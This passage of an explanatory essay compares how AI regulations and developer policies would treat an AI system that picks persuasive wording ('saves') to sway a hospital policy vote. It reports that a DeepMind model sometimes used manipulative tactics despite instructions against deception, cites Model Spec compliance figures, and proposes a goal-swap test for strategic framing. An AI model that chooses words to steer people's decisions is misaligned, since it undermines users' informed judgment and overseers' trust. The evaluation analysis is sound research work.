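Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a plan for managing the risks of more capable models. One of them, Google DeepMind, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its Frontier Safety Framework tracks in September 2025. The concern is that someone could misuse a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

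This threshold is for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It doesn't cover how a model words its answers, so it wouldn't stop one from saying "saves" to Ana. A vote at one hospital is also probably too small to meet the threshold.

The table compares how the texts would treat the system's choice of "saves" in one of Ana's open cases:

| Text | What it mainly rests on | The system hides its aim | The system discloses its aim |
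|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Impaired decisions and significant harm | Probably allows it | Almost certainly allows it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Whose agenda the assistant serves | Forbids it, unless the aim is a developer's | The same |
| Claude's constitution | False impressions, exploited biases and legitimate means | Forbids it | Probably forbids it, but the wording is open to argument |
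| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capability for severe harm at scale | Doesn't address it | Doesn't address it |
| International AI Safety Report (a description, not a rule) | The person's awareness and understanding | Counts it as manipulation | May not count it as manipulation |

### Do the models comply?

A written rule is only evidence of what a developer wants. Anthropic warns in the preface to Claude's constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In Google DeepMind's persuasion experiments, the model sometimes used manipulative tactics even when its instructions forbade deception.

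OpenAI has published compliance figures for its policy. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones, with no attempts to trick the model.

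These scores are weak evidence about framing. Each requirement has fewer than three prompts on average, and Guo and Wolfe don't report a separate rate for steering users. The grader also judges one reply at a time. It could catch a one-sided account of the triage policy, but it would probably not mark down an accurate and complete description that the model chose for its effect.

A better test would have the model describe the policy many times, with a goal that approval would advance in some runs and a goal that rejection would advance in others. If the model switched from "saves" to "abandons" when its goal changed, the developer would know that it was choosing words to influence the verdict. But the test wouldn't reveal a fixed habit from training. An outside regulator could run this test on a finished model but would need the developer's cooperation to check the training.
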